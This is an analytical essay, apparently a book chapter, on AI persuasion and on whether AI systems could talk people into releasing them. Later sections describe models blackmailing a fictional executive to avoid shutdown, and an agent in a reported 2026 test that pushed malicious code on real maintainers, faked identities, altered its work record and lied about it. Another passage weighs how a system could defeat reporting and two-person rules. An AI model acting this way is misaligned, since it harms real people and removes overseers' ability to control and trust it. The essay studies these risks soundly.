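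Liu and colleagues suggested a different explanation for the AI's success in their quiz, which was that it won partly by sounding certain. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders did, and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. The 2026 study found that its AI systems used fewer such words than the humans, so confidence can't explain their lead. The two explanations may apply to different tasks, because a person choosing between two answers to a trivia question has little to go on except how sure the persuader sounds, while a persuader has much more to say about transport policy.

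When the AI was limited to the debaters' speed and length, it still did about as well as they did, even though they had years of competitive training, had spent some sixteen hours preparing and had studied their opponent. It was also roughly twice as persuasive as the ordinary online workers in the earlier experiment, although those workers may have written less. Similarly, in the GPT-4 debates, Salvi and colleagues told the model to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It therefore wrote less than its human opponents, but still did at least as well.

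Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a ceiling on persuasion might still hold for messages of a fixed length. If champion debaters and a frontier AI system achieve the same result with fifty words every minute and a half, there may be little room for anyone to be more persuasive in fifty words. But AI systems can write much faster than that, and people who use them at work expect them to.

### Raising money for charity

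In the fourth experiment, the AI tried to persuade people to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI about an unrelated subject. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and the best won prizes.

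Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person, and the AI raised an extra 21.3p. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. The difference of about 15p is much more certain than the ratio of more than three to one, which many headlines have reported. The margin of error on the canvassers' figure runs from 1.5p to 11.6p, so the true ratio could be below two or above ten.

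The researchers instructed the AI to explain what a donation achieves in practice, a strategy that had worked in their petition experiment. Afterwards, participants rated their partner on seven techniques that might encourage giving, and the AI scored higher on every one. These included emotional appeal, getting people to make a concrete plan, and leading them from a small commitment to a larger one. The ratings don't show that the AI used all seven, because people who have just given away most of a pound may well rate whoever persuaded them highly on every technique.

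The experiment shows that AI is better than these canvassers at online fundraising, but it doesn't show which would do better face to face. Canvassers usually work on doorsteps and in the street, where they can smile, show a badge and see when somebody is about to walk off. In the experiment, they typed to strangers for four hours at a time.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, between four and a half and ten months after the original conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. When people from the charity experiment received another £1, those who had talked to the AI no longer gave significantly more than those who had talked to a canvasser.

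### Studies that find little difference

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and humans. Their measure, Hedges' *g*, expresses the gap between two groups as a fraction of how much individuals typically vary. They estimate it at 0.02 in favour of AI, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. If people's answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.02 would be half a point:

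0.02 × 25 = 0.5.

On the same assumption, the 8.2-point lead over ordinary people in the 2026 study would correspond to a *g* of about 0.33, well outside the margin of error.

The two results don't really conflict, because they concern different systems and different tasks. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, five months before the first experiment with the debaters began. Five of their twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. AI tended to do somewhat worse than humans in the earliest studies, and the average difference gradually rose to zero as newer studies were added. The results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain. This average is evidence against the claim that AI has always been more persuasive than people, but we can't infer much from it about the systems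 of 2026.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the study above, because Hackenburg worked on both and both involved experienced debaters. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 formal debates against 20 people, and five raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21. The raters thought it was clearer and more confident than the humans, but not more convincing, more original or better supported by evidence.

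The model is older than most of those in the 2026 study, which may explain part of the difference. The format probably matters too. In a formal debate, each side tries to beat an opponent in front of raters who score the exchange. In the 2026 study, the persuader only had to change the mind of the person replying, with nobody arguing the other side. Producing facts quickly may help less when an expert can point out which are wrong. If so, the AI's lead should shrink in a real political campaign, where voters hear from both parties, and grow in a private conversation with a chatbot.

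With only 100 debates, a model exactly as good as its opponents could easily have won 45 or 55. The model may therefore be slightly better or slightly worse than experienced debaters, but it is probably not much better.

### Facts and intrigue

Hinton's first premise is that AI systems learn manipulation from human writing, including novels and Machiavelli. The experiments suggest that the systems have learned to be persuasive, but that other techniques work better than the ones he has in mind. Instructions to provide facts worked better than instructions to appeal to someone's values or draw out their feelings, and an instruction to invent facts did not make the systems more persuasive. In *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, an interview for the science organisation Falling Walls, Hackenburg said that AI persuades through "informational density rather than psychological manipulation".

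In the 2026 study, people were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned something, and about as closely associated with changed opinions. If a system makes 37 claims in 14 minutes and the listener can't tell which are false, it may bypass their judgement quite effectively, even if it never flatters or threatens anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues note that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to think of objections.

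The experiments also measured what worked on people who had no secrets to protect and little at stake. Facts are a good way to change someone's opinion about a policy, since most people know little about most policies. They may be much less useful for getting a password from an engineer, and convincingly impersonating her manager would probably work better. None of these studies tested whether AI is good at impersonation, and the instructions to provide information would have made it less likely to try. So the studies show that AI can beat expert persuaders without intrigue, but they don't refute Hinton's claim that the systems have learned it.

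The quiz comes closest to testing deception, because Claude argued for answers it could identify as wrong. It was better at this than people were, which supports Hinton. However, it became less persuasive as the quiz takers came to distrust it, and that result does not support him.

### What paid volunteers cannot show

Nearly all participants in these studies were online workers paid to take part. In the 2026 study they earned about £12 an hour and had to stay for at least two exchanges. Outside an experiment, few people would spend a quarter of an hour reading 300-word messages about transport policy from a stranger, as both large studies acknowledge. Long conversations full of facts change minds most, but they may also be the hardest to get people to have. A persuader's influence on a whole population may well depend more on how many people it reaches than on how persuasive it is.

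People who don't volunteer for such studies may also be harder to persuade. The AI's lead was clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, by age, politics, personality and so on, but everyone in those subgroups had volunteered.

The persuaders and their targets were strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might be much more persuasive than a champion debater. The human experts also worked under restrictions they wouldn't face elsewhere. To keep them from using AI, the researchers blocked copying and pasting for everyone, so a canvasser couldn't paste in prepared answers. Nobody could start typing until the other person had replied. Human persuaders might also do better in speech, since people can say far more words in a minute than they can type, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that the evidence for an advantage from video or skilled listening is so far weak.

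Participants in the 2026 study didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, and it is unclear how knowing would have affected the results. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people who know or suspect that AI is involved judge its arguments more critically. But other research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-written doesn't make it less persuasive, and participants in the GPT-4 debates who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its side, though they may have decided it was an AI because its arguments were good. None of the studies warned participants that the system might be lying to escape human control, which is different from labelling a message as AI-written.

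The stakes were also very low. Participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and only a small reward by trusting the wrong advice in the quiz. In the charity experiment, they could give away at most a pound, which they had been given a few minutes earlier, and the money was for sick and hungry children. Participants didn't have to break an employer's rule, and they couldn't ask a colleague for an opinion before answering.

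## From changed opinions to actions that give up control

Suppose a chatbot spends 15 minutes arguing that AI systems should have free access to the internet, and an engineer's agreement rises by 13 points, about what the AI achieved with the British volunteers. She would still have to act on her new opinion to give a system that access, even though she might lose her job and her employer has probably warned her that the system could try to persuade her. She would also have to stay persuaded until she had finished, which might take a minute if the system only needed a password, or a year if it needed her help again. For the system to keep its access, nobody could find out while there was still time to undo what she had done.

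The debaters and canvassers faced none of these difficulties except in the donation experiment, where people at least had to give up some money. Other evidence covers one or two of the difficulties at a time.

### Choosing a book

Shopping is a better guide to action than an opinion survey because it ends in a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and didn't tell most participants.

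Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked with a chatbot running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each catalogue search by the chatbot returned five matching books, one of them sponsored. One version of the chatbot showed the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally. The other three had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. One of these came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another had instructions to hide what it was doing.

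The table gives the results. The detection score measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. It is averaged over all participants, and those who noticed no bias count as zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
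| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the search page hardly influenced anyone, and neither did the neutral chatbot. The instruction to persuade made a very large difference. If it put nobody off the sponsored books, it changed the choice of nearly half the people who would otherwise have picked something else:

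(61.2 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.47.

All five models did about equally well. The warning and labels may not have helped, since the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books enthusiastically in nearly every conversation. In the conversations where they succeeded, they also tended to add caveats to the other books or describe them so flatly that they sounded unappealing. They seldom made anything up. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these findings are correlations. The approach is very close to that of the parent who mentions only peas and cauliflower, but here it worked on adults. An AI system could describe two possible repairs to an engineer in the same way, with enthusiasm for one and a list of drawbacks for the other.

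The engineer would have more reason to check than the participants did, because very little depended on their choice of book. All five books matched what the participant had asked for, and a computer had picked the sponsored one at random, so it was probably about as good as the rest. Participants could also trade their book for a dollar. Roughly two thirds did so in every group, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. The rates do show that people wanted the books they had been talked into about as much as others wanted the books they had found themselves, but neither group wanted them very much.

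After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about 5% of the people in the three persuasion groups changed their minds and took the dollar, while most who had kept their book still kept it. People may be slow to undo a choice even when they learn how someone steered them into it, though the participants here had little reason to switch.

### Guards who expect to be persuaded

The readers had no particular reason to resist. Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box games are the best-known attempt to find out what happens when somebody does.

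In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a dangerous AI would be safe on a sealed computer, connected to the world only by a chat line to its programmers. He told them it would talk a programmer into letting it out. When they said they would refuse, he offered to play the AI.

The two players type to each other in private for at least two hours. Under Yudkowsky's published rules, the AI player can lie to, plead with, and threaten the gatekeeper within the story, but can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words by accident doesn't count. The gatekeeper must keep talking, but doesn't have to be reasonable and can even drop out of character. Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree.

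Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. Russell would have received $10 for holding out and McFadzean $20, but both let him out. People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He played three more games, won the first, lost the next two, and stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he was losing.

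Other people have continued to play the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), Tuxedage described winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. Tuxedage had lost as the AI before, and went on to lose the next two games as well. The winning method involved a prepared script and a good deal of emotional trickery. Even so, Tuxedage tells gatekeepers that they should win by default and that any exception is a statistical anomaly. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one such exception.

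These games prove little about AI because humans played the AI. At best, the wins show what a determined person can persuade a volunteer to do. Few games have been played, and the people who seek them out may be unusual. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Keeping the transcripts secret makes the results even harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell why the gatekeeper gave in. A gatekeeper who worried about AI might have decided, for example, that news of a win would alarm people in a useful way, which is a good reason to lose a game but not to release a real AI. Yudkowsky's reason for the secrecy is that anyone who read a transcript would say that the winning argument wouldn't have worked on *them*, and would feel safe. He is probably right, since a player facing a different gatekeeper might well use a different argument. One person who read the transcript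 of Tuxedage's win confirmed that the players had followed the rules, but that doesn't settle whether the argument would have worked with anything at stake.

The gatekeeper's job is easier than a real guard's in some ways, because a real system could offer bribes, trick someone, or look for someone else to help it, such as a night cleaner with a phone. The job is harder in other ways, because a real engineer could test a cure the system offered, take a week to think, and ask her colleagues for their views. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply say that it has provided one, and the rules assume that the cure works. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. The gatekeeper also can't talk to a friend.

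The box also contains no real AI, so a gatekeeper who gives in loses only the stake and perhaps some pride. Yudkowsky won both games in which the gatekeeper had $10 or $20 to lose, and one of the three he played for larger sums. You would expect this pattern if people resist harder when they have more money to lose, but five games are far too few to show that the money made the difference.

The wins count against the idea that people who are certain they will refuse actually will. Russell and McFadzean were both sure, and both gave in within an evening. The gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage decided, after some thought, that releasing the AI had been a mistake, but with a real AI this would have come too late. An irreversible action doesn't require a lasting change of mind, so the rapid fading of attitude change is less reassuring than it looks.

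Most people who deal with a capable AI system won't be on guard. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that they will have every incentive to believe what the AI says, unlike the reluctant customer in the usual picture of a salesman at work. The main question will be whether they notice when something is wrong.

### Attachment that nobody planned

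Trust of that kind takes time to develop. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that human persuaders achieve little because they get little time with each person. Friends and spouses probably influence us far more than canvassers do, and an AI companion or assistant could have as much of our time as a spouse does. It also wouldn't have to change anyone's mind permanently, if the person came back before the effect wore off.

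Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, did much more than sign a petition. He transcribed nine conversations with it. In one of them, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, the chatbot says it believes it is a person, discusses its rights and expresses a fear of being turned off. *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports Lemoine's claim that LaMDA asked him for a lawyer, that he invited one to his house, and that the chatbot chose to retain the lawyer. Lemoine also took his concerns about Google to a member of the House Judiciary Committee.

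Google found Lemoine's claims baseless and put him on paid leave, saying he had leaked confidential information and committed several provocative acts (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*). It dismissed him the following month. Lemoine said the lawyer began to worry about being disbarred and backed off.

A chatbot that would seem primitive today led Lemoine, an insider at Google, to break his employer's rules and keep doing so for weeks, and he lost his job for it. But LaMDA gained nothing. Lemoine could publish transcripts and find a lawyer, but LaMDA stayed on computers that Google controlled. He also did everything in public, which can help start a debate about machine rights but would hinder an attempt to secretly move an AI out of the company.

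There is also no sign that LaMDA was trying to recruit Lemoine. In the conversation he published, he told it he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA was trained to continue conversations plausibly, so "yes" was a likely reply.

The campaign for GPT-4o involved many more people. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. Arvind Narayanan, quoted by O'Reilly, has called such changes of personality "a whole new switching cost", meaning that they give people a new reason to dislike changing products. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests, when by its own count about one user in a thousand still chose the model each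 day.

In this case, users got OpenAI to delay retiring GPT-4o for about six months. Hinton's argument about the off switch predicts something similar, except that in his version the system does the persuading. GPT-4o did not need to do this. OpenAI had trained it to be agreeable, at one point so agreeable that the company withdrew an update for flattering people too much, and users who liked the model argued for keeping it. The delay also carried little risk for OpenAI, which only had to keep an old model available to subscribers. A petition would probably not have stopped the company from shutting GPT-4o down if it had believed the model was about to escape.

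In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. It estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many in the second group would have been ill anyway. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London reviewed reported cases that year in *Delusions by design?* and concluded that chatbots may validate or amplify delusional ideas, particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis. They could not tell whether chatbots can cause psychosis in people who aren't already vulnerable.

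The 2026 paper *Who's in Charge?* suggests how this happens. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Roughly one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, often because Claude had enthusiastically confirmed the user's far-fetched theory. Such agreement pushes people further in whatever direction they were already going. One user ends up believing in a new physics and another in a conspiracy among the neighbours, and neither belief would be much help to an AI system trying to obtain a password.

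To manipulate people towards a goal, a system has to push many different people in the *same* direction, whatever they came to talk about. Companion apps already do this in a small way. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in 2025 that popular ones responded to more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint about what they would miss. The goal is to keep users talking, which serves the company whether or not anyone there asked for guilt. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which chatbots with hidden objectives moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Chatbots given only a hidden objective were nearly as effective as those also given explicit psychological strategies. If that result holds up, giving a pleasant companion chatbot such an objective may be nearly all it takes to make it manipulative.

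A misaligned system could use people's attachment to it without having planned that attachment. It might have a million devoted users simply because a company wanted subscribers. Most of them would have no access to anything important, so the system would still have to find the ones who could help it, and ask them without making them wonder why. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes hypothetical AI companions whose opinions someone else could fully control, and which half of their users would bond with over some months. On present evidence, nothing is close to that.

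### Five helpers in five thousand

Many weak attempts could still produce some helpers. The vials example assumed that one person in a thousand helps and about one in a hundred reports the request. At those invented odds, a system that approaches 5,000 people would get, on average, five helpers and about fifty reports. But a lie that one careful person sees through may fail with all the other careful people too, and then the system might get no helpers.

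Now suppose that a single report is enough to get the system switched off. If the system approaches people one at a time, each approach brings a helper with probability 0.001 and a report with probability of about 0.01. The chance that a helper comes before the first report is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.09,

or about one in eleven. It makes no difference whether the system had meant to approach five thousand people or five million, because it would seldom get beyond the first few hundred. To have an even chance, it would need people who were as likely to help as to report it.

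The system could instead send all 5,000 messages in the same minute. The outcome would then depend on whether the helpers could do something irreversible before anyone read the reports. Organisations that want to rely on reporting therefore need someone who reads reports quickly and is allowed to act on one. They also need people to notice that there is something to report, and most of the book buyers did not notice.

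A cautious system may not do best by being as subtle as possible. In the book experiment, the instruction to hide the persuasion cut the share of people who noticed any bias from 22.3% to 14.6%, but it cut the effect on choices proportionally more. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the open persuader won over about 34 more people in every 100, or 1.5 for each person who noticed bias. The covert one won over about 14, slightly fewer than the number who noticed. However, noticing a bias towards certain novels is very different from reporting an AI system to its developer, and a system with months to spend could be more patient than one that had eleven minutes to promote a book.

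A rule that two people must agree is stronger than reporting because it works even if everybody keeps quiet. Suppose that the same 5,000 people work in 2,500 pairs, and that nothing happens unless both members of a pair consent. The expected number of successes falls from five to

2,500 × 0.001² = 0.0025.

The system would have to go through the whole exercise 400 times to expect one success.

The rule has to say *which* two people, though. If any two of the 5,000 will do, the system only has to find two helpers somewhere, and the chance of that is about 96%. The second person also has to make up her own mind. Suppose she approves half of whatever her partner has already approved, because he is usually right and she has other things to do. The system can then concentrate on the partners, and the expected number of successes is

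2,500 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 1.25.

Her habit has made the rule 500 times weaker. A system might even create its own supporter, as one agent did when it created a second agent to back its request to a software maintainer.

Yudkowsky saw in 2002 that his game left out both of these safeguards. He suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers who may free the AI only if they all agree. The AI can talk to each of them in secret, but any of them can report the conversation to the others. He said he didn't have time to run this version himself, and anyone who wanted to try it would have to do so without his help.

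### Against their own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Few studies have tested this prediction fairly.

The debaters and canvassers were trained, but their targets had little or nothing to lose. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to an earlier charity test on the grounds that people often give anyway, and the same objection can be made to the donation experiment. The book experiment had no human salespeople, and it's hard to say that anyone lost by it. In the quiz with paid persuaders, people did lose money by following bad advice, and Claude misled them more effectively than humans did, but those humans were ordinary people working for a bonus.

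Phishing is closer to a fair test. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 study volunteers. Of those who got an ordinary junk message, 12% clicked on the link. The rate was 54% for messages that human experts personalized for each target, and also 54% for messages from a fully automated AI system. This supports the prediction, although the sample was small, the models are now old, and clicking on a link is a much smaller mistake than typing in a password. The automated system was also far cheaper to run, which would matter to anyone making 5,000 attempts.

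*AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites cases against the prediction, including the suicides of a fourteen-year-old and a Belgian man after conversations with chatbots, and a man who set out to kill Elizabeth II after talking with his Replika companion. But the essay says only that AI has been "linked" to the deaths and that Replika "potentially" persuaded the would-be assassin. Some people have also talked others into suicide and murder, and nobody can run an experiment to compare chatbots with humans in this respect.

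The prediction is also ambiguous. A person can act against her own interests knowingly, or because somebody has fooled her about what they are. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say which they mean, and the evidence differs between the two cases.

If they mean people who have been fooled, the prediction looks doubtful. Current systems produce facts faster than any expert, can make one option look better than the others without lying, and in the quiz were better than people at making a wrong answer look right. This should help them disguise a bad choice as a good one. They may also have an advantage with messages that seem authoritative. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a study of 120 people, found that cues of authority had the strongest and longest-lasting effect of the manipulative framings it tested. That study, too, compared kinds of AI message and didn't include professional impostors. The tie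 in the phishing study is a reason to be careful, but I would expect the AI to do better than people if the study were repeated with the systems of 2026 and several weeks of correspondence instead of one email.

If they mean people who know what they stand to lose, their prediction may well be right, because the AI's main advantage over the debaters was that it could supply more information. An engineer already knows what will happen to her if she gives away the password, so more facts about it are unlikely to persuade her.

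## Whether AI systems try to manipulate people unprompted

The chatbots that sold books, raised money for children and beat champion debaters did so because researchers had told them to persuade people. If AI systems manipulated people only on request, they would be dangerous mainly when somebody gave them bad instructions. Hinton's argument requires a system that manipulates people unprompted. The evidence ranges from models that argue for terrible things when told to, through models that blackmailed a fictional executive, to an agent that tried to deceive real programmers in July 2026.

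### Arguing for harmful positions on request

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured whether models will try to persuade someone of a harmful claim, regardless of whether they succeed. They generated 100 statements in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, plainly harmful acts, and undermining human control of AI. They told a model to persuade a user of one of these statements. A second model played the user, whose initial belief in the statement was at most 20 out of 100, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Human judges mostly agreed with the third model.

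Many of the models frequently tried to persuade users, even on subjects such as incitement and radicalisation, where they refuse direct requests for help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to talk the user into joining ISIS. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, argued that hitting strangers with a wrench could be a "necessary, albeit extreme, wake-up call". Other models did better in the paper's examples. A small version of Meta's Llama refused to argue for setting up fake orphanages. Jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get round a model's safety training, made models more willing to try persuasion.

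The models also readily argued against human control when asked, the category closest to Hinton's worry. But a model that makes this case on request may be no more committed to it than a student assigned that side in a debate. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested obedience to an explicit instruction, whereas a misaligned system might build up a user's trust over months without being told to. They suggest that complying with such requests and manipulating people unprompted may be correlated. Even so, a model could refuse every request in the study to avoid suspicion and still manipulate people for its own reasons.

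### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, describes simulations that Hinton cites as evidence that models already resist being shut down. Nobody told the model to threaten anyone in these simulations. The researchers gave it control of a fictional company's email and, in the best-known version, told it to advance American competitiveness. The model could learn from the emails that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive planned to shut the model down at five that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair.

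The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Many models facing replacement still blackmailed the executive even when the company's plans didn't conflict with their goal. Telling the models not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail much less common but didn't eliminate it.

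Anthropic acknowledged that the choice was artificial. The researchers had closed off most of the other ways the model could protect its goal, and they had put the affair in the emails for it to find. Language models are trained on many detective stories, where compromising letters are often used for blackmail, so the model might have been continuing a familiar plot rather than trying to survive.

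Anthropic tested whether the model was merely playing along with a story by having Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs it concluded were real, but in only about 7% of those it concluded were tests. If it had been playing along, you would expect more blackmail in the runs it considered tests. However, this wasn't a proper experiment, because the model's own conclusions determined the two groups, and whatever led it to call a run real might also have led it to blackmail.

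Anthropic's models from autumn 2025 onward almost never blackmailed anyone in this test. By then the scenario was famous, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse in some of their tests. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement would remain if the model believed the situation was real.

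### The incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models to learn what they can do before criminals or the models themselves use those abilities in public. In late July 2026, it was running a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on the morning of 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The team found that an agent had been trying to get malicious code into real, publicly used software, and stopped every run within about an hour.

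The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. It had failed to solve the challenge by the intended route and had wrongly concluded that the software project was part of the challenge. The project's maintainers had nothing to do with the test.

The agent looked into who these people were, submitted a change to the software with malicious code hidden in it, and used several false identities it had created to press a maintainer to accept the change. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agent posted endorsements from accounts it controlled, to make it seem that other programmers supported the change, and emailed developers under invented names. When another user of the site publicly identified the code as malicious, the agent altered the record of its work, claimed the code had got in by accident,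 and timed further endorsements to look independent. It also considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the change.

(Field's account of Christiano's lecture, in which the agent hacked the maintainer's email and created a second agent to support its request, differs from AISI's summary, which describes false identities used by a single agent.)

After the discovery, AISI's staff reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

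| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in about 21% of its runs. If the runs were independent, a true rate between about 11% and 35% would fit that result, but they weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Most of the 17 actions also came from one agent's long campaign, so they amount to far fewer than 17 separate pieces of evidence. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were attempts to find a way into the simulated network.

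AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. It said the incident was the first time it had seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. In the other break-ins that summer, agents got in by hacking and didn't deceive people. The Record notes that earlier cases of deception documented by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, involved automated graders.

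The attempt at manipulation failed. The maintainer was in the position where people best resist persuasion, because a stranger wanted something and checking strangers' code was part of the job. The agent invented several supporters, but their support could not change what the code did. AISI was less reassured, saying that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

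### How much the test conditions explain

AISI had given the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block dangerous cyber activity, to find out what the models could do without them. AISI points out that the public doesn't get these models under that combination of conditions. Anthropic said its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

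Open access and missing filters explain how the agent could reach a real maintainer, but not why it lied to one. A filter blocks certain behaviour, so switching it off reveals what the model does without it.

The agents' instructions also help explain their behavior. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but nobody had told them what they could do on the open internet. Nobody had told them not to trick people either. AISI says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well would need to be told this. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going outside the test. An agent that has an impossible task and no permission to give up will tend to look for unusual solutions. But in some runs, the agent went outside the test even though it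 had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

The most important uncertainty is whether the agent thought the people were real. Cybersecurity exercises often include fictional people whom the participants are supposed to fool. If the agent took the maintainer for one of them, it made a factual mistake rather than choosing to harm somebody. AISI said in August that its evidence on this was mixed. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes some of the agent's written reasoning. Early on, the agent ruled out one method because it would mean "causing real-world harm — that's completely off the table". It then went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation. Eventually it wrote that this was happening "on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and continued.

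Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise this reasoning. At one point, the smaller model interrupted its summary with a refusal to help with deceiving maintainers or avoiding detection, then resumed summarising.

### The investigations that followed

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on the same day in October. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in a simulation and gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had supposedly done so far. In some runs they let it continue, and in others they asked it whether going ahead would cause harm. They also rewrote the summary several times to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

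The warnings didn't change how often Mythos 5 attacked. It frequently concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave reasons that didn't support the conclusion. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

According to the Indian Express, the researchers never found Mythos 5 using bad reasoning to conclude that a target was real. Its mistakes always supported continuing with the task. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, the psychological term for reasoning towards the conclusion one wants. A model that was only confused about what was real should sometimes also mistake a simulated person for a real one.

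The targets in these experiments were in fact simulated, so Mythos 5 might have noticed something artificial about its surroundings, correctly concluded that the targets were simulated, and then justified that conclusion badly. Its reasoning would then be a poor guide to its behaviour, but the behaviour would be somewhat less alarming. However, in July it went back and forth in the same way about people who were real. This explanation also makes the mismatch between its answers and its actions hard to explain. If it had known that the targets were simulated, it would have had no reason to answer that they would come to harm.

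The question and the attack came from different runs, so the mismatch doesn't mean that the model weighed the harm and attacked anyway. The question itself may have prompted Mythos 5 to consider harm that it would otherwise have ignored. If so, the model had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it during the task, and asking a model about its values would be a less reliable way to test them.

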